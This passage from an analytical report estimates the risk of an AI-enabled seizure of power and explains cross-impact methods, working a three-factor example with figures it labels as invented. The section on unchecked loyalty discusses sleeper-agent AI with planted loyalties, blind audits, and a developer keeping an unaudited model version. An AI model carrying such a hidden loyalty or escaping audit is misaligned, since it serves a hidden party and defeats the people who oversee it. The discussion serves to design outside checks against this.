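Civilian adoption is faster. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, and that weekly users of its government version have grown about eightfold since February 2026. On October 27 it announced discounts that also cover state and local agencies. Business Today notes that nobody has independently verified the company's usage figures. The figures also measure how many people work with AI, not how many it has replaced, so they are weak evidence for this factor.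 An analyst would want separate evidence on the police, whose patrols and arrests are harder to automate than their paperwork.

A calculation shows how much would have to change. Suppose AI systems filled 1% of the roles at the end of 2026, an invented figure. To reach a third ten years later, the share would have to grow by about 42% every year:

(0.333 / 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 1.42

Many technologies have grown this fast from a small start, but the pace is harder to sustain in later years. A few pilot projects are enough to go from 1% to 2%, while going from 20% to 30% means cutting a large share of the remaining posts, against opposition from the people who hold them.

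Much of the work would also require robots. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced, but it acknowledges that matching people at every task will take significant technical progress. Working factory robots raise the probability moderately, since ten years is long enough for cheap and capable ones to arrive, though a production line is far more predictable than a street or a battlefield.

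AI models also fall short at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. So the answer for Automated force is a clear no today. A yes by 2036 requires better machines, a government willing to give them these roles, and enough time to deploy them.

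### Unchecked loyalty: what outsiders can test

The wording of this threshold matters more than any single piece of evidence. If "verify" meant certainty that a system has no hidden loyalty, the answer would arguably be yes already, and the probability would be close to one. Under the weaker standard used in the example, outsiders can verify whose orders the AI follows if an independent body has enough access to test the strongest systems, and if its tests would find most planted loyalties. A blind trial could check the second condition. Developers would plant a loyalty in some copies of a model, and auditors would have to work out which ones.

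Researchers have already built basic AI systems with hidden aims, which Forethought calls "sleeper agents". This raises the probability moderately, but it doesn't show that anyone has planted a loyalty in a system that a government relies on, or that such a loyalty would stay hidden during a determined search. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would notably raise the risk of a coup only in AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

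Hindustan Times reports that AISI, Frontier Design and the evaluation organisation METR tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them. This lowers the probability, since at least one leading developer gives independent evaluators access. But testing whether a model is dangerous or misbehaves may not show whom it obeys.

Evaluators also need to know which version they are testing. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards. So a developer can keep a version that behaves differently from the public one. Outsiders who examine only the public version can't tell what the other version would do for the people who run the company.

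Forethought recommends a more thorough audit of the model, its training data and its training code. It also recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering with a model. An auditor who can only send questions to a finished system covers a small part of this.

The weight given to a promise of better access should depend on who can withdraw it. A company can end a voluntary pledge to admit evaluators at any time, and a voluntary accord between companies and a government has the same weakness. Either should lower the probability slightly, and by more once evaluators are working and publishing their findings. A law is harder to escape, but an analyst should count it only after it takes effect, and should check what it requires auditors to examine. An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety policy could miss a hidden loyalty.

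Forethought takes a similar view of safeguards in general. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power, but expects some to hold because no single party can remove them. Its examples are government oversight and terms of service that the technology enforces.

Outsiders can also see only part of how governments use AI. The Intercept, the news site that published Biddle's report, had to sue for the records, and Anthropic's emails with the Pentagon became public through a court. This secrecy raises the probability a little, although the same cases show that courts can still force disclosure.

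On the weaker standard, the answer today is probably no. It could become yes if developers or governments shut the evaluators out, perhaps on grounds of national security, or if the systems become too sophisticated for the evaluators' tests. Evaluators with weaker AI than the developer's are at a disadvantage, so a "yes" for Lead would make a "yes" here more likely too, and the cross-impact matrix has to include that link.

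### The example's three values

The evidence supports a direction for each factor but not a specific probability. Every figure below is invented to show how an analyst could present an estimate so that others can check it.

For Lead, suppose the analyst takes two views seriously. On the first, competition continues much as it has since 2024, and the chance that one project gets far ahead by 2036 is 0.15. On the second, AI research begins to feed on itself, and the chance is 0.60. She gives the first view a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third:

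P(Lead) = 2/3 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.30

For Automated force, she splits the question. She gives a probability of 0.50 that machines able to do a third of the roles arrive early enough, and of 0.40 that the government then puts them in those roles by 2036:

P(Automated force) = 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

For Unchecked loyalty, it is easier to start from the "no". Outsiders must keep their access for the whole ten years, which she gives a probability of 0.90, and if they do, their tests must also keep up, at 0.83:

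P(Unchecked loyalty) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25

She can check each ten-year probability P by converting it into a yearly chance, 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). This formula assumes that the chance of the condition first appearing is the same every year. It probably isn't, and for Automated force it should be lowest at the start. Still, some people find it easier to spot a wrong yearly figure than a wrong ten-year one.

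| Factor | Range (invented) | Central value (invented) | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.5% |
| Automated force | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| Unchecked loyalty | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 2.8% |

The range for Lead runs from the first view alone to the second view alone. The other two ranges come from varying both inputs at once. For Automated force, the bottom of the range is 0.30 × 0.20 and the top is 0.70 × 0.60.

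Another analyst could accept all the evidence above and still choose 0.10 or 0.50 for Lead, because the evidence does not determine the weights of the two views or the probabilities within them. The values 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 are inputs for the example's arithmetic, not estimates for any country.

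## Building a cross-impact matrix and testing it

The values 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 describe Lead, Automated force and Unchecked loyalty separately. Forethought expects these conditions to reinforce one another, so how often they would occur together also matters. A cross-impact matrix adds this information one pair at a time.

### From a card game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to find out whether people could base a forecast on their views of how future events affect one another. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they first used the idea in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card described one possible event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over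 and changed the probabilities of other events as the back instructed. The events that happened made up a scenario. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes did better by investing in a different event that would make it more likely.

In 1968, Gordon and Hayward wrote a program at the University of California, Los Angeles that played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) reports that they tried it on a past decision, the deployment of Minuteman missiles, and on the future of transport. Political forecasters also took up the method; Gordon's bibliography includes a CIA analysis of Rhodesia's future.

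The program had two weaknesses that later authors tried to fix. First, one event could raise another's probability P to at most 2P − P², however strong the link between them, so an event at 20% could rise only to 36%. Second, when an event failed to happen, the program left all the other probabilities unchanged.

According to Gordon, Murray Turoff avoided random draws by assuming that events with a probability below 0.5 did not occur and that the rest did. In the example, all three conditions are below 0.5, so this rule would produce only the scenario in which none of them holds. An analyst worried about rare combinations needs a method that gives every scenario a probability.

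### One simulated round

Gordon's later version works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the analyst judges that Lead would raise Automated force from 0.20 to 0.30 and Unchecked loyalty from 0.25 to 0.40. These figures are invented, as are all the others for the example in this section. One round might go like this:

1. The program picks a factor at random, say Lead, and a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.21. This is below 0.30, so Lead occurs.
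2. The program adjusts the other two factors. The odds of Automated force rise from 0.25 to 0.43, which is a probability of 0.30. The odds of Unchecked loyalty double from 0.33 to 0.67, a probability of 0.40.
3. The program picks Automated force and draws 0.64. This is above 0.30, so Automated force does not occur.
4. The absence of Automated force makes Unchecked loyalty less likely. By itself it would lower the probability from 0.25 to 0.19, which means multiplying the odds by 0.69. The odds are now 0.67 × 0.69 = 0.46, a probability of 0.32.
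5. The program draws 0.52 for Unchecked loyalty, so that does not occur either. The round ends in the scenario with Lead alone.

The program repeats this many times, and the share of rounds that end in each scenario serves as an estimate of its probability.

Estimates based on how often a scenario appears in simulated rounds are poor for rare scenarios. In the 1,000 rounds that Gordon and Hayward ran, a scenario with a true probability of one in a thousand would appear once on average and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all. An analyst needs roughly 100/p rounds to bring the typical error down to a tenth of a scenario's probability p, which is 100,000 rounds for this scenario.

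A computer can do that easily for three factors. But with eleven factors of three outcomes each, the average scenario has a probability of about one in 177,000 and needs about 18 million rounds. Roponen and Salo (2023) point out in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that the scenarios a simulation estimates least accurately could still have serious consequences. They and their colleagues at Aalto University in Finland therefore calculate scenario probabilities directly.

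### The multiplier

Salo and colleagues express the link between two outcomes, A and B, as a cross-impact multiplier:

C = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = P(A | B) / P(A)

The multiplier is how many times as likely A becomes once the analyst knows that B occurs. A multiplier of 1 means the outcomes are unrelated, 2 means B doubles the probability of A, and 0 means they never occur together.

Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so the multiplier is the same in both directions and each pair of events needs one estimate instead of two. Gordon calculates that ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and forty require 1,560, and warns that estimating them is tedious. With multipliers, the numbers drop to 45 and 780.

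The multiplier is the same in both directions, even when causal influence runs mostly one way. A project that gets far ahead may make its AI harder for outsiders to check, while a lack of outside checks may do little to put a project ahead. The multiplier measures how much learning one fact should change the analyst's probability for another, whatever the cause. Roponen and Salo give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm in the same building. Neither sets off the other, but someone who hears one should expect the other, because a fire triggers both.

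The order of events doesn't matter either, as long as both fall within the period. But Schindler quotes research by Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that people often took the question to mean "if A happened first, how likely is B?" The answers to that question need not be symmetric. In the example, the analyst should ask how likely Automated force is to arise by 2036 if Lead arises in the same period, whether before or after Automated force.

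A multiplier also has an upper limit. Two outcomes can't occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs at all, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). Dividing by P(A) × P(B) gives:

C ≤ 1 / (the larger of P(A) and P(B))

Common outcomes therefore can't have large multipliers. If either of two outcomes has a probability of 0.50, neither can be more than twice as likely when the other occurs.

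### The example's matrix

The analyst has reasons to expect all three pairs to occur together more often than they would by chance. Rapid progress could cause both Lead and Automated force, and a dominant project could outmatch its evaluators. An army that relies on AI may classify it and shut the evaluators out. These reasons support multipliers above 1 but don't determine their size, so the values below are invented.

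| Pair | Multiplier | Joint probability | Effect of knowing that one holds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and Automated force | 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.09 | Lead raises Automated force from 0.20 to 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Lead and Unchecked loyalty | 1.6 | 1.6 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.12 | Lead raises Unchecked loyalty from 0.25 to 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Automated force and Unchecked loyalty | 2.0 | 2.0 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.10 | Automated force raises Unchecked loyalty from 0.25 to 0.50 | 4.0 |

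A pair of yes/no factors needs only one multiplier. Lead and Automated force occur together with probability 0.09, so Lead occurs without Automated force with probability 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The probabilities of the other two combinations also follow by subtraction. A pair of factors with three outcomes each needs four multipliers, and the marginal probabilities then determine the other five.

### Judgements that cannot all hold

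Suppose the analyst had given Automated force and Unchecked loyalty a multiplier of 5. Unchecked loyalty would then raise the probability of Automated force from 0.20 to 5 × 0.20 = 1.00, which is extreme but possible. Automated force, however, would raise the probability of Unchecked loyalty from 0.25 to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is impossible. The joint probability would be 0.25, which is higher than the 0.20 probability of Automated force alone. An expert who checked only the first calculation would miss the error.

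A subtler error comes from forgetting what the absence of a condition implies. The analyst puts Automated force at 0.20 overall and at 0.30 if Lead holds. Asked about a world without Lead, she sees no reason to change her mind and answers 0.20. But Lead has a probability of 0.30, so these answers imply an overall probability of

0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.23

and not 0.20. If she keeps her other two figures, the probability without Lead has to be

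(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.157

If the presence of Lead makes Automated force more likely than average, its absence must make Automated force less likely than average.

Gordon and Hayward's program treated absence this way, leaving the other probabilities unchanged when an event did not happen. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the starting probabilities mean. According to Gordon, experts in the first applications judged each event's probability by assuming that the others had not occurred. If 0.20 was estimated that way, it is the probability without Lead, and 0.23 is a correct overall probability. In the example, though, each starting probability covers every future, so 0.20 is already the overall probability. Experts giving probabilities for a matrix need to know which kind they are being asked for.

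Salo and colleagues derive a general check from this arithmetic. For any outcome, the multipliers across all outcomes of another factor must average 1 when weighted by those outcomes' probabilities. Automated force has a multiplier of 1.5 with Lead and about 0.786 without it, and 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.786 ≈ 1. If every multiplier in a row of the matrix is 1 or more, and at least one is above 1, the row contains an error.

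Conditional probabilities can also be too low. Gordon's example is a pair of events with probabilities of 50% and 60%. Out of 100 imagined futures, they must occur together in at least 10. The probability of the less likely event given the other must therefore be between 10/60 (0.17) and 50/60 (0.83). The conditions in this report's example are rare enough that no two of them have to occur together, so only the upper limits apply.

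Judgements that pass every check on pairs can still conflict as a group. Suppose the analyst kept 1.5 for Lead and Automated force, but chose 2.8 for Lead and Unchecked loyalty and 3.6 for Automated force and Unchecked loyalty. Each figure is below its limit, and the joint probabilities are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.18. Unchecked loyalty has a probability of 0.25, so it occurs without Lead 0.04 of the time and without Automated force 0.07 of the time. All three conditions must therefore hold at least 0.25 − 0.04 − 0.07 = 0.14 of the time. But Lead and Automated force occur together only 0.09 of the time, so no set of scenario probabilities can match these three judgements.

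Such conflicts are hard to spot in a large matrix. Roponen and Salo show how easily they arise with an invented island, Soisalo, which has to choose among nuclear power, renewables and energy storage. The multipliers for these choices look sensible, but the joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewables add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

### What the pairs leave open

The example's judgements are coherent, but they don't determine t, the probability that all three conditions hold. Given t, the single and pairwise probabilities determine the probabilities of the other seven scenarios. For example, Lead and Automated force hold without Unchecked loyalty with probability 0.09 − t, and Automated force holds alone with probability 0.20 − 0.09 − 0.10 + t = 0.01 + t. No scenario can have a negative probability, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.09. The table shows both extremes and two values in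 between, all of them invented.

| | Lead | Automated force | Unchecked loyalty | If the conditions were unrelated | Lowest t | Maximum entropy | Highest t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.015 | 0 | **0.056** | 0.090 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.045 | 0.090 | **0.034** | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.060 | 0.120 | **0.064** | 0.030 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 0.180 | 0.090 | **0.146** | 0.180 |
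| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.035 | 0.100 | **0.044** | 0.010 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 0.105 | 0.010 | **0.066** | 0.100 |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | 0.140 | 0.030 | **0.086** | 0.120 |
| 8 | No | No | No | 0.420 | 0.560 | **0.504** | 0.470 |

Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives 0.015 for the first scenario, but this ignores the multipliers. To get a single figure that accounts for them, the analyst can choose the maximum-entropy distribution among those that match her judgements. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly probabilities are spread. Maximizing it adds no dependence among the three factors beyond what her pairwise judgements specify.

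For yes/no factors, "no added dependence" has an exact meaning. The link between any two factors has to be equally strong whether or not the third condition holds. Statisticians measure such a link with an odds ratio, here the odds of Unchecked loyalty when Automated force holds divided by the odds when it doesn't. Setting the ratio with Lead equal to the ratio without it leads to the equation

t × (0.09 + t) × (0.01 + t) × (0.03 + t) = (0.09 − t) × (0.12 − t) × (0.10 − t) × (0.56 − t)

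Trial and error gives t ≈ 0.056, where both ratios are about 3.8. Gordon's simulation would give a similar figure, 0.060 or 0.064 depending on which factor comes last.

If all three conditions hold with probability 0.056, exactly two hold with probability 0.142, exactly one with 0.298, and none with 0.504. If the conditions were independent, the last three figures would be 0.140, 0.425 and 0.420, and the probability of all three would be about 0.015. The multipliers therefore nearly quadruple the probability of all three conditions. They also make none more likely and exactly one less likely, but hardly change the probability of exactly two.

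Maximum entropy is a convention for choosing one value when the judgements allow a range. The original judgements allow anything from 0 to 0.09, and the evidence does not favour the maximum-entropy value of 0.056 over 0.03 or 0.08. This uncertainty matters more than moderate errors in the pairwise judgements, since raising any one of the three multipliers by 0.5 moves the maximum-entropy value only to between 0.066 and 0.069.

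With three factors, the analyst can close the gap by also asking how likely Unchecked loyalty is if Lead and Automated force both hold. Maximum entropy implies 0.056 / 0.09, or about 0.62. If she thinks an army that depends on one dominant project would almost certainly keep outsiders away, she might answer 0.80, which makes t equal to 0.072. Roponen and Salo note that an analyst can add judgements about three or more factors to their method, but that collecting them all is usually impractical. With eleven factors, she would have to judge 165 groups of three.

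### Calculating bounds instead of a single figure

Salo and colleagues don't fill the gap. They calculate the lowest and highest risk that the judgements allow, and they keep the judgements coherent while the expert is still giving them. For the example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Give each scenario an unknown probability.** The eight unknowns, p₁ to p₈, can't be negative and must add up to 1.
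2. **Turn each judgement into an equation.** P(Lead) = 0.30 becomes p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 0.30. The multiplier of 1.5 for Lead and Automated force becomes p₁ + p₂ = 0.09.
3. **Show the expert what is still possible.** Before she gives the next multiplier, the computer finds the lowest and highest values consistent with her earlier answers. For Automated force and Unchecked loyalty, these are 0 and 4, so she would learn at once that 5 is impossible.
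4. **Accept a range if she is unsure.** An inequality then replaces the equation.
5. **Find the extremes.** The computer searches all the permitted scenario probabilities for those that make the risk as low, and then as high, as possible.

Step 3 also catches conflicts that involve more than two factors. If the expert had already given 2.8 for the pair Lead and Unchecked loyalty, and 3.6 for the pair Automated force and Unchecked loyalty, the computer would allow only values between 2.3 and 3.3 for Lead and Automated force. She could then choose a value in that range or reconsider an earlier answer.

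The range depends on which outcome the analyst is interested in. In the example, the probability that all three conditions hold (t) lies between 0 and 0.09, that at least two hold between 0.13 and 0.31, and that at least one holds between 0.44 and 0.53. The probability of "at least two" is highest when all three never hold together, because the pairwise overlaps then fall in separate futures. An analyst who wants the worst case for a seizure of power therefore can't just choose the highest t, but has to maximise the overall chance of a seizure, which also depends on how likely one is in each scenario.

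If she gives ranges for the multipliers, the range of results widens. With 1.2 to 1.8 for Lead and Automated force, 1.3 to 1.9 for Lead and Unchecked loyalty, and 1.5 to 2.5 for Automated force and Unchecked loyalty, the upper limit on the probability that all three conditions hold rises from 0.09 to 0.108. If she also gives ranges for the marginal probabilities, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and the search becomes much harder for large sets of conditions.

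Salo and colleagues tested the method with data on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium. Nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and the decay of the barriers, combined to form 1,152 scenarios. They wanted an upper bound on the probability that radiation would exceed a safety threshold. The marginal probabilities alone gave a bound of 0.576. Adding multipliers for factors that influence each other directly lowered it only to 0.571. When they also assumed that six factors were almost unrelated, with multipliers between 0.995 and 1.005, the bound fell to 0.427. They stress that these figures illustrate the method and don't indicate how safe the repository is.

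In that case, learning which factors were unrelated reduced the bound far more than learning how the others were linked, partly because there were many unrelated pairs and their permitted ranges were very narrow. An analyst studying AI-enabled seizures of power would struggle to justify such narrow ranges, since fast AI progress alone could affect most of her factors, so her bounds would probably stay wide.

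An analyst can sometimes reach a decision even when the bounds are wide. Under the rule Salo and colleagues propose, a system is safe enough if the upper bound on its risk is below the highest tolerable level, and unsafe if the lower bound is above that level. Otherwise, the analyst has to collect more information.

### Fitting judgements that conflict

Experts don't always have the time or patience to revise a matrix until it is coherent. Roponen and Salo accept conflicting judgements and look for the scenario probabilities that come closest to them. They keep the marginal probabilities exactly as stated and minimise the sum of squared errors:

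Σ (fitted joint probability − C × P(A) × P(B))²

The sum covers every pair of outcomes that has a stated multiplier. Schindler describes an earlier use of least squares for this purpose by Mitchell and Tydeman in 1978. Roponen and Salo's contribution is to build up the scenarios one factor at a time, which keeps the calculation small:

1. Start with the marginal probabilities of one factor, say Lead.
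2. Add Automated force. Find the probabilities of Automated force with and without Lead that best fit the stated multiplier.
3. Multiply to get the probabilities of the four combinations.
4. Add Unchecked loyalty. Find its probability in each of the four combinations so that its links with both earlier factors fit as well as possible.
5. Multiply again to get all eight scenarios, and continue in the same way if there are more factors.
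6. Work out which multipliers the result implies, compare them with the stated ones, and ask the experts to reconsider those that differ most.

The last step is important because a fit can turn an impossible judgement into an extreme one. If the analyst had given Automated force and Unchecked loyalty a multiplier of 5, the fit would lower it to 4, the highest possible value. Unchecked loyalty would then be certain whenever Automated force held, although she probably meant only that the two are closely linked.

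The order of the factors can also affect the result, as the conflicting multipliers from earlier (1.5, 2.8 and 3.6) show. In this table, "fitted together" means that the computer adjusts all three pairs at once.

| | Stated | Fitted together | Lead first, then Automated force, then Unchecked loyalty | Automated force first, then Unchecked loyalty, then Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and Automated force | 1.5 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
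| Lead and Unchecked loyalty | 2.8 | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Automated force and Unchecked loyalty | 3.6 | 3.27 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Probability of all three | none possible | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.115 |

The first two factors keep their stated multiplier, and only the multipliers for later pairs change to resolve the conflict. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that early factors probably have more influence, and advise starting with those that later factors don't affect. In the example, Lead would come first if the analyst thinks that competition between AI projects affects the army more than the reverse.

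In their own tests, the order of the factors had only a small effect. They generated ten random distributions over 6,561 scenarios, calculated the multipliers from each, and rebuilt the distributions with the factors in five different orders. The average difference in a scenario's probability was less than 0.000005. But multipliers calculated from an actual distribution can't conflict with one another, so these tests are weak evidence of how much the order matters when judgements conflict.

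In the tests, the rebuilt distributions matched every marginal probability and every multiplier exactly, but they still differed significantly from the originals because information about pairs doesn't capture the dependence among three or more factors. Roponen and Salo call this a worst case, since random distributions have no simple structure.

For the same reason, many sets of scenario probabilities may fit the judgements equally well, and the answer then depends on the software and its starting point. Roponen and Salo chose a starting point that gives results close to a uniform distribution, in which all scenarios are equally likely. This choice is not fully neutral, because closeness can be measured in more than one way. For the example's original multipliers, the set with the smallest squared distance from uniform gives a probability of 0.09 that all three conditions hold, which is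 the top of the possible range. The maximum-entropy set gives 0.056. An analyst who uses such software should report the possible range along with the software's figure.

### The Finnish Defence Forces case

Roponen and Salo applied their method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Military and research experts chose eleven factors, such as printing costs and the use of printed spare parts in a crisis, each with three possible outcomes. They rated the links from −3 to 3, and Roponen and Salo converted these ratings into multipliers from one third to 3. The experts could also mark pairs of factors where knowing the outcome of one would not help predict the other once the outcomes of certain other factors were known.

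Some ratings conflicted. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis* (Haapasalo, 2024) reproduces one row of multipliers, which covers what stable growth of the global printing industry would imply for printing costs. The multipliers are 1, 2 and 1 for outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their probability-weighted average is 1.4, but it has to be 1, because stable growth can't double the chance of one cost level without making another less likely.

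The method still produced probabilities for all 177,147 scenarios in 3.9 seconds on a laptop, whereas fitting all the pairs together would have needed more memory than the researchers' computers had. The results gave a 41% probability that printed spare parts would matter little in both peace and crisis. They also suggested that such parts would play almost no role in either unless the forces first built up a library of digital models to print from, so Roponen and Salo concluded that the forces should start early if they wanted the option. The finding about the library is useful to a planner even if the 41% is wrong, because it identifies a step that has to come first.

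Marking pairs as uninformative made the calculation manageable, but it is a strong judgement. Suppose the analyst in the example judged that, once she knows whether Automated force holds, learning whether Lead holds would not change her probability for Unchecked loyalty. The two would still be linked through Automated force, but with a multiplier of about 1.13, which would contradict the 1.6 in the matrix.

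The rating scale would be too narrow for rarer dangers. The Finnish experts gave a probability of 0.01 to printed parts being crucially important in peacetime. With a maximum multiplier of 3, no single piece of news could raise this above 0.03, however strong the link. Some of the conditions for a seizure of power may be just as rare and much more closely linked, so an analyst would need larger multipliers.

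### Multiplying the odds

Selwyn Enzer had already objected to limits of this kind in Gordon and Hayward's formula, and multiplied odds instead. Multiplying the odds of an event by 20 raises its probability from 20% to 83%. Haapasalo proposes the same change for Roponen and Salo's method, in slides that set out a plan for a thesis. The multiplier C now applies to the odds:

P(A | B) = C × P(A) / (1 − P(A) + C × P(A))

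Applying an expert's multiplier to the odds, not the probability, keeps the resulting probability from exceeding 1. If Automated force multiplies the odds of Unchecked loyalty by 5, the probability of Unchecked loyalty rises from 0.25 to 0.625. Multiplying the probability itself by 5 would give 1.25.

The drawback of this change is that the multiplier is no longer the same in both directions. If the probability of Unchecked loyalty given Automated force is 0.625, both occur with probability 0.20 × 0.625 = 0.125. If Unchecked loyalty multiplies the odds of Automated force by 5, the probability of Automated force rises from 0.20 to 0.556, and both occur with probability 0.25 × 0.556 = 0.139. The expert has to say which direction she means, and can contradict herself if she gives both.

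Even with this change, some answers are impossible. If Unchecked loyalty multiplied the odds of Automated force by 20, the probability of Automated force given Unchecked loyalty would be 0.83. Both would then occur with probability 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.21, which is more than the 0.20 for Automated force alone. The analyst still needs the coherence tests, but fewer of her answers will fail them.

### Jackson and Lawton's criticism

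Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, concluded that the method, as it then stood, had too many problems with probability to serve as a quantitative technique. They still recommended it for promoting discussion and thought some of its results could be a rough guide. They also derived bounds on the probability that several events all occur, or all fail to occur, and suggested using these bounds instead of simulation.

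The Aalto methods deal with much of this criticism. Salo and colleagues calculate bounds and stop experts from giving conflicting judgements, while Roponen and Salo find the closest coherent set when conflicts remain. But coherence is a low standard, because an analyst could replace 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0 with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the matrix would still pass every test, even though it would now imply that the three conditions make each other less likely.

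The method also depends on how well people judge such links. Gordon acknowledged that it sometimes assumes estimates of conditional probabilities are more accurate than estimates of ordinary ones, and that nobody had proved this. Roponen and Salo cite evidence that people estimate relative sizes better than absolute numbers, which favours asking for multipliers, but that evidence comes from research on counting. Salo and colleagues suggest checking how often outcomes matched the stated multipliers in old cross-impact studies. An analyst could start sooner by asking her experts to judge links between events that will be settled within a year, such as a new defence contract and a change in evaluators' access. With enough such pairs, she could see whether the experts tend to set their multipliers too high or too low.

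## Cross-impact methods without probabilities, and whether scenarios need them

Multipliers require marginal probabilities, which many experts are reluctant to give. Roponen and Salo note that most cross-impact methods attach no probabilities to scenarios. A prominent example is cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001 and published in 2006. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others, and the analyst keeps only the scenarios whose outcomes support one another.

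### Scores, sums and the consistency rule

Critics of the older methods objected to building complex calculations on expert judgement, according to Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. His own method needs only addition and comparison:

1. **Score the direct influences.** An expert judges how each outcome of one factor affects each outcome of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to 3 (strongly promotes). Influence has a direction, so the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A get separate scores.
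2. **Add them up.** The analyst picks a scenario. For every possible outcome of a factor, she adds the scores it receives from the outcomes that the scenario gives to the other factors. The total is the outcome's impact score.
3. **Compare.** The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other outcome has a higher impact score than the one in the scenario. Ties are allowed.

In symbols, a scenario z is consistent if

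Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every factor j and every outcome l of that factor. Here zᵢ is the outcome of factor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for its influence on outcome l of factor j.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree with it or be indifferent. They influence one another's opinions. For example, Tom thinks highly of Helen, and Ray likes to contradict Max. Two of the 243 possible scenarios are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so the method can reveal indirect links that nobody scored.

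An analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repair it. She changes every factor that breaks the rule to its highest-scoring outcome, which may make other factors break it, and then repeats the step. One of Weimer-Jehle's starting points reaches the second consistent scenario after five rounds. Others may never settle and instead cycle through the same few scenarios.

### Two survivors out of eight

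Suppose the analyst scores the links from Lead to Automated force and to Unchecked loyalty at 1 each, and the link from Automated force to Unchecked loyalty at 2, with the same scores in the reverse direction. These scores are invented, like all the example's numbers. A "yes" in one factor promotes "yes" in the other and hinders "no" by the same amount, and a "no" does the reverse. The impact score of "no" is therefore the negative of the score of "yes", so the table shows only the score of "yes". A positive score requires "yes", a negative score requires "no", and zero allows either.

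| | Lead | Automated force | Unchecked loyalty | Impact scores for "yes", in the same order | Consistent? | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, 3, 3 | Yes | 0.056 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0, −1, 3 | No | 0.034 |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 0, 3, −1 | No | 0.064 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | −2, −1, −1 | No | 0.146 |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 2, 1, 1 | No | 0.044 |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 0, −3, 1 | No | 0.066 |
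| 7 | No | No | Yes | 0, 1, −3 | No | 0.086 |
| 8 | No | No | No | −2, −3, −3 | Yes | 0.504 |

Only the "all three" and "none" scenarios remain. Other positive scores would give the same result, because in any mixed scenario of three yes/no factors, one factor differs from the other two, and both of those count against its outcome.

The six discarded scenarios have a combined probability of 0.44 in the joint distribution from the previous section. That total doesn't depend on the maximum-entropy convention, because any increase in the probability of "all three" lowers the probability of "none" by the same amount. Lead on its own, one of the six, is 2.6 times as likely as all three conditions together.

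The two methods disagree because the consistency rule ignores the marginal probabilities. Lead raises the probability of Automated force to only 0.30, so Automated force remains unlikely even when Lead holds. But under the consistency rule, any net influence towards "yes", however slight, makes "yes" the only permitted outcome.

Weimer-Jehle's mathematics also allows a factor to influence itself, so the analyst could give every factor a constant score of 3 towards "no" to reflect that none of the conditions is likely. The impact score for Lead in the first scenario would then drop from 2 to −1. Only "none" would remain in the set, so the most worrying scenario would be excluded.

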